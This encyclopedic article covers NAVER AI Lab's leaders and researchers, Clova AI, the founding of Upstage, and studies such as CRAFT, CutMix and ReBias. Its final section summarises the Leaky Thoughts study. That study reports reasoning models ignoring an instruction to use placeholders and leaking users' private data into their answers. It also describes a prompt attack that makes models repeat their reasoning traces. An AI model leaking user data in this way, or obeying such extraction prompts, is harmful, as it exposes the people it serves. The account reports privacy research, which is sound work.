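# NAVER AI Lab: its leaders and leading researchers, 2017 to 2026

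## Clova AI, the research lab and the founding of Upstage, 2017 to 2020

NAVER AI Lab is the medium- and long-term artificial intelligence research group of NAVER, which runs South Korea's largest search portal. The computer scientist Jung-Woo Ha became the lab's head in October 2020. Four of its researchers, Sangdoo Yun, Dongyoon Han, Sanghyuk Chun and Seong Joon Oh, became known for work on reliable image recognition. Before October 2020, much of NAVER's AI research took place in Clova AI, a larger organisation that also built commercial products. Sung Kim, a software engineering professor from Hong Kong, ran Clova AI from 2017 until 2020, when he left with two colleagues to start the company Upstage.

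### NAVER's AI organisations

NAVER was founded in 1999. It set up NAVER LABS as its research and development division in 2013 and made it a separate subsidiary in January 2017. NAVER LABS works on self-driving vehicles, robots and indoor mapping, and produced the translation app Papago and the web browser Whale. In June 2017 NAVER agreed to buy the Xerox Research Centre Europe in Grenoble, France, which had more than 80 staff according to NAVER LABS's *제록스리서치센터유럽(XRCE), 네이버랩스와 한배 탄다* (2017). The centre became NAVER LABS Europe. By the end of that year it had about 100 employees working on machine learning, computer vision, language processing and ethnography, as its director of science Florent Perronnin wrote in *The start of something big and an invitation to come join us* (2017). NAVER LABS Europe is part of NAVER LABS and is separate from NAVER AI Lab.

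Clova began as the name of a voice assistant, which NAVER introduced in March 2017 and put into a smart speaker. The brand soon covered speech recognition, chatbots and text recognition too, and the organisation behind it became a "company-in-company", NAVER's term for a unit that operates much like an independent firm. Clova had about 700 employees in November 2022, the reporter Yuri Choi wrote in *Naver AI Team Integrated into Naver Cloud... Expecting B2B Business Synergy*. On 2 January 2023, NAVER merged Clova into NAVER Cloud, the subsidiary that sells computing services to other businesses, although observers had expected a spin-off. The merger also brought in Papago, Whale and the workplace software NAVER Works. It increased NAVER Cloud's staff from about 900 to about 2,000, as Choi reported in *Nakao Restructures Organization for New Year... Tightening Global Market Strategy*.

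NAVER AI Lab kept its own name throughout these changes. A recruitment page, NAVER's *Teams*, lists it beside NAVER Cloud AI, the successor to Clova, but the two were not clearly separated in practice. Two days after the merger, NAVER (2023) announced that its teams had published 107 papers at leading AI conferences in 2022, up from 69 the year before. NAVER credited most of them to Clova and Papago, and quoted Ha on the subject as head of NAVER AI Lab. Journalists have since combined the names. Asia Economy's *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon* describes Ha as the former head of "Naver Cloud AI Lab". In April 2024, NAVER (2024) reorganised again, replacing its five remaining in-house companies with 12 specialised units.

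### Robustness and trustworthy machine learning

Robustness is how well a model keeps working on inputs that differ from its training data. Models usually fail on such inputs because they have learned the wrong cue. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook that Oh co-wrote after moving to the University of Tübingen, gives the example of a classifier that recognises cars. The body of the car is a robust cue because it is what makes the label correct. A highway in the background is a spurious cue because it appears with cars in most training photographs but has no causal connection with the label. Ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from relying on the highway. A model that does so can score very well on test images from the same collection and then fail on a car in a field.

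Robustness is part of the wider field of trustworthy machine learning, which also covers explainability, reliable estimates of uncertainty, fairness and privacy. The field is concerned with how a model reaches its answer as well as whether the answer is right. NAVER lists the same topics under "Trustworthy AI", one of nine headings in its description of the lab. Others include generative models, language models and healthcare, so the robustness research was one part of a broad programme.

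### Sung Kim

Kim came to AI through software engineering. As a student at Daegu University, where he earned his first degree in 1996, he wrote Kkachine, Korea's first automated search engine according to the Milken Institute's *Sung Kim*. A year before graduating, he co-founded Nara Vision, which ran one of the country's first webmail services. He earned a doctorate in 2006 at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on using machine learning to predict software bugs. After a postdoc at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 2009, where his papers on bug prediction and automatic code generation won four awards from the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Most Koreans who have heard of him know him from his online course "Deep Learning for Everyone", which had more than 6 million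 views by October 2020, according to Upstage's *Former Naver Clova Ai Head, Professor Kim Sung-Hoon* (2020).

In 2017 he went on leave from HKUST to become the founding head of Clova AI, where he led AI research and development across NAVER and its messaging affiliate LINE. *Upstage founding story* (Haley, 2022), an article on Upstage's own site, says he grew the team from 3 people to 150. An event biography on Slashpage says he recruited more than 120. These figures are compatible, since the first is the team's size and the second is the number of hires, but neither comes from NAVER.

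In April 2018 Kim's university, HKUST, announced a joint AI laboratory with NAVER and LINE, NAVER's first with any university (HKUST, 2018). The sponsorship was small, at HK$2.46 million over three years. It funded up to five doctoral fellowships a year, with possible internships at NAVER, and research on subjects such as hand tracking, object detection and automatic dialogue.

### Jung-Woo Ha

Ha ran the research side. He earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Seoul National University (The Korea Times, *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI*, 2025). He joined NAVER LABS as a staff research scientist in 2015.

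Sources differ on when Ha began leading Clova AI Research and NAVER AI Lab. SEMICON Korea's speaker biography, *Jung-Woo Ha*, says he has led both "since 2015", which cannot be literally true because NAVER launched Clova only in 2017. The Org's *Jung-Woo Ha* also lists both posts after a 2015 start, but dates neither. Asia Economy's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* gives the most precise sequence. It places him at NAVER LABS from 2015, as head of Clova AI Research for three years from 2017, and as head of NAVER AI Lab from October 2020. This sequence fits both Clova's launch date and the title NAVER gave him in January 2023, so 2015 is best read as the year he joined the company.

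For three years, Kim was responsible for Clova AI as a whole and Ha for its research unit. Ha's new post began in the same month that Kim announced Upstage. The biographies list Ha's two research posts in sequence, but it is unclear from them whether the lab was the old unit under a new name. NAVER's research spending also changed at about the same time. From autumn 2020, according to Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, the company invested heavily in very large language models, and it presented the first, HyperCLOVA, in 2021. Ha remained at NAVER until the South Korean president recruited him in 2025.

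### CRAFT, a text detector

CRAFT, which finds the text in a photograph so that software can then recognise the letters, shows how closely research and products were linked in the Clova years. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Character Region Awareness for Text Detection* and gave their affiliation as Clova AI Research. Two of the five researchers were Han and Yun, who were also starting the vision research that later made them known. The corresponding author, Hwalsuk Lee, led Clova's text recognition work and co-founded Upstage the following year.

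Most detectors of the time drew one box around each word. A single box fits badly when a word is very long or runs along a curve, as on a round shop sign. CRAFT looks for individual characters and then joins them up. For every pixel, a neural network outputs two numbers:

- the region score, the probability that the pixel is the centre of a character;
- the affinity score, the probability that it is the centre of the gap between two neighbouring characters of the same word.

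The training target for each character is a blob that is brightest in the middle and fades towards the edges. The researchers stretch and tilt it to fit the character's box. The target for a gap is a similar blob between two adjacent boxes. The network needs only a small patch of the image to find a character or a gap, however long the word is.

The difficulty was data. Public collections of real photographs mark words, and marking every character by hand would have cost too much. Baek and colleagues first trained the network on synthetic images, where the position of each character comes for free. They then ran this interim model on real words, split its output into characters, and used these guesses as labels for further training. The number of letters in a word's transcription gave them a check on each guess. If a word *w* has *l* letters and the model finds *c* characters, the confidence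 in the guess is

s(w) = ( l − min( l, |l − c| ) ) / l

If the model finds six characters in an eight-letter word, the confidence is 0.75. The training error at each pixel is the sum of the squared errors of the region and affinity scores, multiplied by this confidence, so doubtful labels count for less. When the confidence falls below 0.5, the procedure discards the model's character split, divides the word into equal widths and sets the confidence to 0.5.

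To find words in a new image, the software keeps every pixel where either score exceeds a threshold, groups the pixels that touch, and draws the smallest rotated rectangle around each group. For curved text, it traces a polygon along the line of characters.

Baek and colleagues tested CRAFT on six public benchmarks. The scores below are H-means, which combine precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the text that the detector finds) on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the best competing detector in their comparison.

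| Benchmark | Content | CRAFT | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICDAR 2013 | English, text in focus | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| ICDAR 2015 | English, incidental text | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| ICDAR 2017 | Nine languages | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| MSRA-TD500 | English and Chinese, whole lines | 82.9 | 81.5 |
| TotalText | Curved words | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| CTW-1500 | Curved lines | 83.5 | 75.6 |

CRAFT's gains are largest on curved text, as expected from its design, and under two points on three of the other datasets. Some competing models learn to detect and read text together, and for these the table gives results for the detection part alone. In a separate comparison with the full systems, one of them, FOTS, beat CRAFT on ICDAR 2015 with a score of 89.8.

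The paper also claims that CRAFT is robust, because it did well on three datasets without fine-tuning on them. The result on TotalText is the clearest evidence for this. For MSRA-TD500, the researchers added a rule that merges neighbouring boxes, because that dataset labels whole lines. For CTW-1500, they left CRAFT unchanged but trained a small additional network on the dataset's own training images, so that result is only partly a test on unfamiliar data. The model did worse on Arabic and Bangla, whose letters join up in writing and did not appear in the synthetic images. Korean, Chinese and Japanese characters have a nearly constant width and are easy to separate, which suited a company whose main markets were Korea and Japan.

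*Character Region Attention For Text Spotting* (2020) kept CRAFT as its detector, added two outputs for the orientation of characters, and attached a component that reads the text. Seven years after CRAFT appeared, *Developing an OCR model for Extracting Information from Invoices with Korean Language* (2026) still treats it as a reference point for curved and deformed text, but describes it as computationally demanding because it is built on VGG16, an older image network.

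### The founding of Upstage

Lee had come to AI late. He wrote his doctorate on video compression at the Korean technical university KAIST and worked on security cameras at Samsung Techwin. While he was there, a paper from the AI company DeepMind prompted him to buy a graphics processor and start experimenting. He moved to the games company NCSOFT and then to NAVER. He said in a talk, summarised by KAIST (2022), that his success with text recognition at NAVER led to responsibility for all of Clova's computer vision.

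The third founder, Lucy Park (Eunjeong Park), joined the Papago translation team in 2016 after a doctorate in data mining at Seoul National University. Her best-known contribution was honorific translation. Korean verb endings change with the speaker's relation to the listener, and Park spent several years trying to capture the full system without success. According to Asia Economy's *The AI Boom Has Arrived... Don't Chase the Future*, she eventually succeeded by sorting sentences into two classes, honorific if they ended in "-nida" and informal otherwise, and giving users a switch.

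Upstage announced its launch on 13 October 2020, with Kim as chief executive, Lee as chief technology officer and Park as chief science officer. Other early members came from the internet company Kakao, Nvidia and eBay. Kim said they founded the company because many businesses had plenty of data and large IT departments but no experience of putting AI to use. According to Haley, he had noticed this while meeting firms on NAVER's behalf. Park's reason was that they had developed technology for particular services at NAVER, but the three wanted to sell the technology itself and bring it to more people. Lee told the KAIST audience that large corporations find it hard to change established systems because they have to keep their services stable.

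These are the founders' own explanations, and none of them is a complaint about NAVER. Asia Economy reported in *Key Developers from Naver, Rumors of 'Daum' Acquisition* that their departure was a considerable shock to the company. By the end of that year, however, Upstage was working with the NAVER Connect Foundation on Boostcamp AI Tech, an intensive AI training course.

At first Upstage offered to identify problems in a client's business that AI could solve, build a basic model and the system around it, train the client's employees, and help design an AI team. It gave free online consultations to attract customers, and in December Upstage (2020) announced a Hong Kong branch under Park. More than 100 companies asked for advice within the first year, by Haley's count, mostly about document recognition, personalised recommendation and search by meaning. Upstage then developed packaged software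 for these tasks, called AI Pack, which it planned to release in the second half of 2022. In an early trial at the fashion retailer Brandi, the recommendation software raised click-through and purchase rates to up to twice those of the existing algorithm, according to Upstage's own figures. The document software extracted text from scanned pages and images, a field Lee had led at Clova.

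## Joint research on robust image recognition, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, Yun, Han, Chun and Oh worked together to make image recognition more robust. Some of this work used data augmentation, which alters training images so that a model cannot depend on one small detail. The rest dealt with shortcuts, which are spurious cues like the highway in photographs of cars. The researchers built a training method that reduces a model's reliance on shortcuts, and later studied why neural networks use some shortcuts rather than others.

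### Backgrounds and arrival at NAVER

Yun earned a doctorate in computer vision at Seoul National University in 2017 for research on tracking moving objects in video. Yun gives no date for joining NAVER, but was at Clova AI Research by 2019, when CRAFT was published. Han joined NAVER in January 2018, after co-writing the 2017 paper on PyramidNet, an image recognition network, and placing fourth in object localisation at that year's ImageNet competition.

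Chun arrived in February 2018 from the internet company Kakao. After a master's degree at KAIST, Chun had spent two years at Kakao building recommendation systems for news, web comics and music, according to a CV (Chun, 2023). Chun also worked on products at NAVER, including software that turns a person's handwriting into a Korean font. Chun was a technical leader at NAVER AI Lab in 2020 and 2021, and from February 2022 led its machine learning research team of five to ten people.

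Oh studied mathematics at Cambridge and in 2018 finished a doctorate on the privacy and security implications of computer vision at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany. Oh (2024) says he spent three and a half years at NAVER AI Lab but gives no starting date. The 2019 CutMix paper lists him at LINE Plus, which had its own part of Clova AI Research, so he probably arrived in 2018 or 2019.

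The table shows the order of authors on their main joint papers, with the year of publication.

| Work | First author | Others of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of regularisation methods (2019) | Chun | Oh, Yun, Han |
| CutMix (2019) | Yun | Han, Oh, Chun |
| ReBias (2020) | Hyojin Bahng, Korea University | Chun, Yun, Oh |
| AdamP (2021) | Byeongho Heo and Chun, equally | Oh, Han, Yun |
| ReLabel (2021) | Yun | Oh, Han, Chun |
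| Shortcut-cue study (2022) | Luca Scimeca and Oh, equally | Chun, Yun |

The first author on a machine learning paper has usually done most of the work, but the author lists do not show whose idea each project was. Oh was also the corresponding author of ReBias. Han is not the first author of any of these six papers, but led other work in the same period, such as the image network ReXNet (2021).

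### CutMix

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its training images, which makes the model less likely to memorise the originals. The simplest forms are flipping and cropping. By 2019 researchers also used two stronger forms, Cutout and Mixup. Cutout blacks out a square of the image, so that the model has to recognise a dog from its legs, for example, when the head is hidden. Mixup blends two whole images and blends their labels in the same proportion.

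Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that Cutout wastes the pixels it deletes, and that Mixup produces unnatural images which confuse a model about where the object is. CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one training image, fills the hole with the same region of another, and mixes the labels by area:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

ỹ = λ y_A + (1 − λ) y_B

Here x_A and x_B are the two images, and y_A and y_B are their labels. The mask M is 1 where image A stays and 0 where the patch goes, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. λ is the share of image A that is kept. For each new image, the procedure draws λ at random between 0 and 1, then makes the patch √(1 − λ) times the width and height of the full image.

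Suppose image A shows a dog, image B shows a cat, both are 224 by 224 pixels, and λ is 0.75. The patch is 224 × √0.25 = 112 pixels on each side, so it covers a quarter of the picture. The label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat, and the model has to recognize both animals from partial views.

The proportional label accounts for much of the benefit. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, CutMix reduced the error of a large PyramidNet from 16.45% to 14.47%. When Yun and colleagues gave each mixed image only the label of its larger part, the error was 15.89%. When they weighted the two labels equally, whatever the size of the patch, it was 15.17%.

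Their main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. All figures below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Baseline | Mixup | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 76.3 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Localisation, ImageNet | 46.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Localisation, bird photographs | 49.4 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 54.8 |
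| Accuracy under attack (FGSM) | 8.2 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 31.0 |
| Detecting unfamiliar images (AUROC) | 87.3 | 49.3 | 68.7 | 94.4 |

The 2.3-point classification gain required almost no extra computation. It was slightly larger than the gain from replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters.

In the localisation tests, a model trained only on class labels has to indicate where the object is. CutMix improved results a great deal on birds but by less than one point on ImageNet. With VGG, an older network, it scored 43.5 on ImageNet, below the 45.8 of ACoL, a method designed for localisation. Starting from a network trained with CutMix also raised the scores of two object detectors by 0.9 and 1.1 points, while starting from one trained with Mixup lowered both scores.

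CutMix gave the best accuracy under FGSM, an attack that changes every pixel very slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. But the model was still wrong on more than two thirds of the images. FGSM also takes only a single step, and attacks that repeat the step many times are harder to resist. The result for covered objects is more convincing. When Yun and colleagues blacked out parts of the test images, CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although the CutMix model had never been trained on blacked-out images.

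The last row of the table comes from a PyramidNet trained on CIFAR-100. A detector used the network's confidence to separate familiar images from unrelated ones, a task on which guessing scores 50. CutMix improved the detector's score, Cutout lowered it, and Mixup lowered it to the level of guessing. So the three methods differ much more in their effect on a model's confidence than on its accuracy.

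Yun and others extended CutMix to video in 2020, and a method published in 2022 adapted it for classes with few training examples. According to Yun, Mixup and CutMix had become a de facto standard by then. Yun and Chun also contributed to a theoretical analysis, published that year, of how Mixup and CutMix differ. The analysis led to a hybrid of the two methods.

### ReBias

CutMix makes a model use more of the image but does not target any particular shortcut. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) addressed shortcuts directly. In one example, most of the frogs in a collection of images sit in swamps, so a model can use the swamp as a shortcut for recognizing frogs.

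One remedy is to collect photographs of frogs in deserts, which is expensive. Another is to label the shortcut in every image and train the model to ignore it. That works for an applicant's gender, which is often on record, but nobody can list and label every possible texture. Bahng and colleagues noticed that it is often easier to build a biased model, one that can use little except the shortcut. For texture, this is a network that only processes small patches. In their ImageNet experiments, the main network could combine information across 435 pixels and the biased one across only 43. For video, the biased network processed single frames, so it could recognise a swimming pool but not the motion of swimming.

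ReBias trains the main model, *f*, to be statistically independent of the biased model, *g*. Two quantities are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so the researchers used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(U, V) = ‖C_UV‖²

C_UV is a generalised covariance matrix that compares nonlinear features of U with nonlinear features of V. The double bars denote its size, calculated much like the sum of the squared entries of an ordinary matrix. Mucsányi and colleagues give a similar explanation in their textbook. With the Gaussian-shaped similarity function that ReBias uses, HSIC is zero exactly when U and V are independent.

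In practice the software estimates HSIC from a batch of *m* images. It measures how similar each pair of images is according to *f*, and again according to *g*, and subtracts the averages. This gives two tables of similarities, F and G. A simple form of the estimate is

HSIC ≈ trace(F Gᵀ) / (m − 1)²

which multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The score is high when both models treat the same pairs as alike. A frog in a swamp and a bird in a swamp may look alike to the texture model, and a penalty on HSIC then pushes the main model to separate them. It also pushes the main model to group images that the texture model separates, such as frogs against different backgrounds.

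The full training objective is

min over f of { L(f) + λ · max over g of [ HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g) ] }

where L is the usual classification error, and Bahng and colleagues set both weights, λ and λ_g, to 1. Training alternates between the two models on every batch:

1. Update *f* to reduce its classification error and its dependence on *g*.
2. Update *g* to reduce its own classification error while increasing its dependence on *f*.

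The second step makes the biased model, *g*, follow the main one, so the main model has to differ from every biased model of that type that *g* can become, not just from one fixed model.

Two models that both predict the label well must agree to some extent, so they cannot be fully independent. HSIC therefore acts as a penalty rather than a strict requirement. Bahng and colleagues proved that, for linear models and normally distributed inputs, independence means that the two models rely on directions at right angles to each other, but they had no full equivalent of this result for neural networks.

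Their most controlled test was Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own colour, which appears with probability ρ during training. In the unbiased test the colours are random, so only a digit's shape helps to identify it. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the unbiased test for ordinary training, ReBias and RUBi, a rival method that gives more weight to examples that the biased model gets wrong.

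| ρ | Ordinary, original | RUBi, original | ReBias, original | Ordinary, repeat | RUBi, repeat | ReBias, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 0.997 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 35.5 | 62.0 |
| 0.995 | 72.1 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 65.8 | 75.8 |
| 0.990 | 89.1 | 93.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 84.4 | 87.6 |

ReBias helped most when the colour was almost perfectly reliable. In the original results, RUBi was better at the two weaker levels of bias, and even ordinary training did slightly better than ReBias at ρ = 0.990. Chakraborty and Das also tested lower values of ρ, down to 0.85, and ordinary training stayed marginally ahead of ReBias throughout. They reported matching the original figures to within 1%, but only some of their figures were that close. In their repeat, ordinary training did much better at 0.997, which cut the advantage of ReBias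 from 31 points to 13, and RUBi no longer led at 0.995.

The tests on natural images gave smaller gains. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, ReBias raised accuracy from 90.8% to 91.9%. To approximate an unbiased test, Bahng and colleagues grouped the images by texture and gave more weight to unusual combinations of texture and class. On this measure, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks misclassify, it rose from 24.9% to 29.6%. For video, the researchers trained a model on ordinary clips of ten actions and tested it on clips of a mime artist performing them without props or scenery. ReBias raised accuracy from 18.9% to 22.4%.

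Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet result because training broke down after the first pass through the data. Their graphics card had too little memory for the original batches of 128 images, so they used batches of 16. The original researchers confirmed that HSIC needs large batches. A batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs of images to compare, compared with only 120 in a batch of 16. The failure therefore shows that the method depends on suitable hardware, but it is weak evidence about whether the published ImageNet figures are right.

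Mucsányi and colleagues still teach ReBias in their textbook as a way to make one model differ from another. In 2021 Chun and Song Park proposed a different method, StyleAugment, which uses augmentation to reduce texture bias. Another approach, in a 2024 paper on NAVER AI Lab's publication list, treats dataset bias as a problem similar to mislabelled examples.

### AdamP and ReLabel

AdamP is an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. According to Yun, common optimisers can make the weights grow too quickly, which slows learning, and AdamP counters this by adding a projection step to each update. Bahng and colleagues included AdamP as an option in their code for ReBias.

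ReLabel corrects the labels of ImageNet, which gives each training picture only one label even when it shows several objects. Yun and colleagues released new training labels that identify several objects in a picture and their locations. Yun reports that the new labels improved accuracy on ImageNet and other tasks.

### Which shortcuts networks prefer

ReBias requires the researcher to know in advance which shortcut a model will take. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) asked what a network does when several cues are equally good. They adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists watch which rule a person uses to sort cards.

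In an example with three colours and three shapes, the first colour always appears in training with the first shape and label 1, the second colour with the second shape and label 2, and so on. A model can therefore label every training image correctly from colour alone or shape alone. The test uses all nine combinations. A model that relies only on colour gets all nine right when the labels follow colour, but only three when they follow shape. Accuracies of 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape therefore identify a model that uses only colour.

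The researchers trained a simple feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer ten times each. Their first dataset, DSprites, contains plain geometric figures whose colour, scale, shape and orientation served as competing cues. All three networks relied overwhelmingly on colour. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour, the networks relied most on scale. On UTKFace, a collection of labelled face photographs, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no cue dominated as strongly as colour had.

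In their explanation, many different weight settings fit the training data perfectly, but some produce a model that uses colour and others a model that uses orientation. If the colour settings take up far more of the space of possible settings, training is more likely to end at one of them. To look for evidence of this, Scimeca and colleagues first trained models to use the less popular cues, using data that contained all combinations of cues and was labelled by the chosen cue. They then shifted each model's weights by varying amounts and trained it again on the ambiguous data. Models that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used orientation soon drifted towards colour. The researchers also traced paths between the weights of pairs of models, keeping the training error at zero. On the path from colour to orientation, the models used colour almost until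 the end.

Simple cues may take up more space because a network can represent them in more ways. Earlier theoretical work had found that the probability of getting a function *f* from randomly chosen weights is roughly limited by

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where *a* and *b* are constants and K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *f*. The probability falls exponentially as the function becomes more complex. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues used the size of the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, as even the largest network they tried could not memorise it.

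This ranking matches the order of preference exactly, but it covers only four cues, and the researchers made no such estimates for faces. The experiment with shifted weights gave a slightly different order, with shape ahead of scale. The formula also applies to weights chosen at random, whereas training changes them step by step. The evidence supports simplicity as an explanation for the strong preference for colour, but is weaker for the order of the middle cues.

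Tests of this kind cannot show which cues a model uses on natural data. In the experiments, every cue predicted the label perfectly and the classes were balanced. In real data, one cue is usually more reliable than another, and a model might use a complex but reliable cue over a simple one that often fails. The method also finds only labelled cues. On UTKFace, age, gender and ethnicity together could not account for the models' perfect training performance, and the researchers suspected an unlabelled cue. They concluded from the preference for ethnicity that networks tend to rely on skin colour, but ethnicity labels also correlate with facial features and hair, and the experiment did not separate these. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, with two classes for faces and three for geometric figures, so the order of preference may not hold for larger models and more complex images.

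Scimeca and colleagues found that balancing a dataset so that its cues are equally informative does not make a model use them equally. They argued that people therefore have to intervene in training when the easy cue is socially harmful. Chun helped organise a 2022 tutorial on shortcut learning at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Scimeca and Oh continued to work together after Oh left NAVER. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2024 paper by them and two others on training groups of models that differ from one another.

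## Oh's university group and the work of Yun, Han and Chun, 2022 to 2026

Oh and Chun have left NAVER. Oh moved to the University of Tübingen in 2022 and to KAIST in 2026. Chun began a doctorate at Princeton University in autumn 2025. Yun is a research director at NAVER AI Lab and an adjunct professor at Seoul National University. Han is a senior research scientist at the lab and an adjunct professor at KAIST. Much of their work since 2022 concerns large pre-trained models, which others adapt or use as assistants.

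### Oh's research programme

Oh was at NAVER from 2018 to 2022, according to the biography in NAVER LABS Europe's *Scalable trustworthy AI* (2022), a talk announcement. He stayed three and a half years, so he must have arrived in the second half of 2018. In Tübingen he founded a research group called Scalable Trustworthy AI, which he now leads as an associate professor at KAIST. He says he spent four years in Tübingen, which puts his move to KAIST in 2026. The biography in ICML's *Seong Joon Oh invited talk* (2026), for a workshop on 10 July, still lists the Tübingen post, so he either moved after that date or had not updated the biography.

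Scalable Trustworthy AI uses "scalable" to describe solutions that apply widely and people can deploy on a large scale. Oh is particularly interested in getting human guidance cheaply. ReBias, which needs no labels for shortcuts, was an early example.

In the 2022 talk, Oh distinguished "what" a model does from "how" it does it. A classifier that recognises cars by the highway behind them gets the "what" right and the "how" wrong. He said researchers had been turning to the "how" for about five years, but mostly by building another benchmark, fixing the ingredients that each method could use, and comparing scores. In his view, this encourages complicated tricks that fit only the benchmark. He wanted new types of ingredients instead, and accepted that they would make fair comparison harder. The shortcut-cue study supports him on one point, that labels alone do not always determine which cue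 a network learns.

A 2023 project with Han and Yun trained image classifiers using the mouse traces, clicks and timings recorded as people label images, which dataset builders normally discard. Yun reports that training on these "annotation byproducts" can make classifiers more robust by bringing them closer to the way people recognise objects. The Tübingen group later advertised a two-year post for a researcher to collect more such data, including gaze patterns and corrections.

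Oh turned to general-purpose assistants in a talk in August 2025, *Deploying General AI in the Private World* (2025). He said that they were not yet ready to transform productivity, despite their results in mathematics and coding, and named three obstacles:

- encoding what people want in all its nuance;
- managing the feedback needed to align and debug a system;
- ensuring privacy, compliance and trustworthiness.

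Privacy, a subject of his doctorate, has been the main theme of his recent work with Yun.

### From training data to reasoning traces

Their first joint study of privacy in language models was ProPILE (2023), a tool for checking whether a model will reveal a person's private information. The next was on membership inference, which means working out whether a model's training data included a given text, a question of interest to copyright holders. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2025), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues found that membership inference attacks work on large language models if the attacker has enough text. Earlier research had largely concluded that they fail, and that apparent successes came from flawed tests that allowed shortcuts. The 2025 method combines weak evidence from many paragraphs, so it can succeed on long documents and collections where a test of a single sentence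 fails.

Both studies dealt with data from a model's training. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) examined data that users give an assistant while using it. Yun and Oh were the corresponding authors, NAVER funded the work, and the other three authors worked at Parameter Lab, a research organisation that Oh advises. The study is based on contextual privacy, the idea that an assistant may pass a user's medication history to a doctor but not to a travel website. Green and colleagues checked both the final answer and the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer.

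For the main test, they created 20 fictional users with 26 pieces of information each, such as name, age and health conditions. They combined these with eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, which gave 4,160 prompts. Each prompt contains the full profile and asks for one item, and the model must decide whether to share it. The instructions tell the model to write placeholders in its reasoning instead of the real values. Utility is the share of appropriate items that the model discloses, and privacy is the share of prompts on which it discloses nothing inappropriate. In a second test, models carried out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites.

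The 13 models ranged from 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and eight of them were reasoning models. Reasoning usually made a model more useful, but it did not always improve privacy. In the main test, all four reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open Chinese model, disclosed more private information in their answers than the original did. One of the four, s1.1, scored 27 points lower on privacy than the original.

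The first two columns of figures below show how often the reasoning traces contained private data and how often they contained a placeholder. The last two show what happened when the researchers replaced every private value in the trace with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer.

| Model | Traces with private data (%) | Traces with a placeholder (%) | Change in utility (points) | Change in privacy (points) |
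|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 0.5 | −13 | +6 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 52.9 | 0.4 | −15 | +3 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 53.7 | 0.2 | −15 | +4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 51.4 | 0.5 | −12 | +2 |
| s1-32B | 19.1 | 0.8 | −10 | 0 |
| s1.1-32B | 78.0 | 0.9 | −3 | +10 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.6 | 1.1 | −2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5 | 5.4 | +5 | 0 |

The models almost never followed the instruction about placeholders. Enforcing it from outside lowered utility by 8 points on average and raised privacy by only 3 points. It did not improve privacy for QwQ or DeepSeek-R1, because these two models take the data from the prompt rather than from their own reasoning.

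A private value in a trace does harm only if somebody else sees it. Sometimes the model reveals it by continuing to reason in its answer, which happened in 5.6% of outputs on average and in 26.4% for s1. In one case DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age for a restaurant booking, then started reasoning again and wrote that the user was 41. An attacker can also ask for the trace. Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat any text beginning with a typical opening of a reasoning trace, such as "Okay,". In 24.7% of cases this produced at least one private item that a similar attack on the prompt had missed. Because the private data is already in the prompt, only these additional items count as a new risk from reasoning.

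To study longer reasoning, the researchers made three models reason for a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The software inserted a phrase such as "But, wait," whenever a model was about to finish early. Going from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the privacy of the answers by 9.9 points on average, but private data also appeared in the reasoning traces 12.4 points more often. Utility fell by 7.8 points for one model and 3.5 for another, and changed little for the third. The models shared less data overall, including data they should have shared. Green and colleagues suspect that the inserted phrases made the models reconsider their first decision, so the result may not hold for a model that reasons for longer without them.

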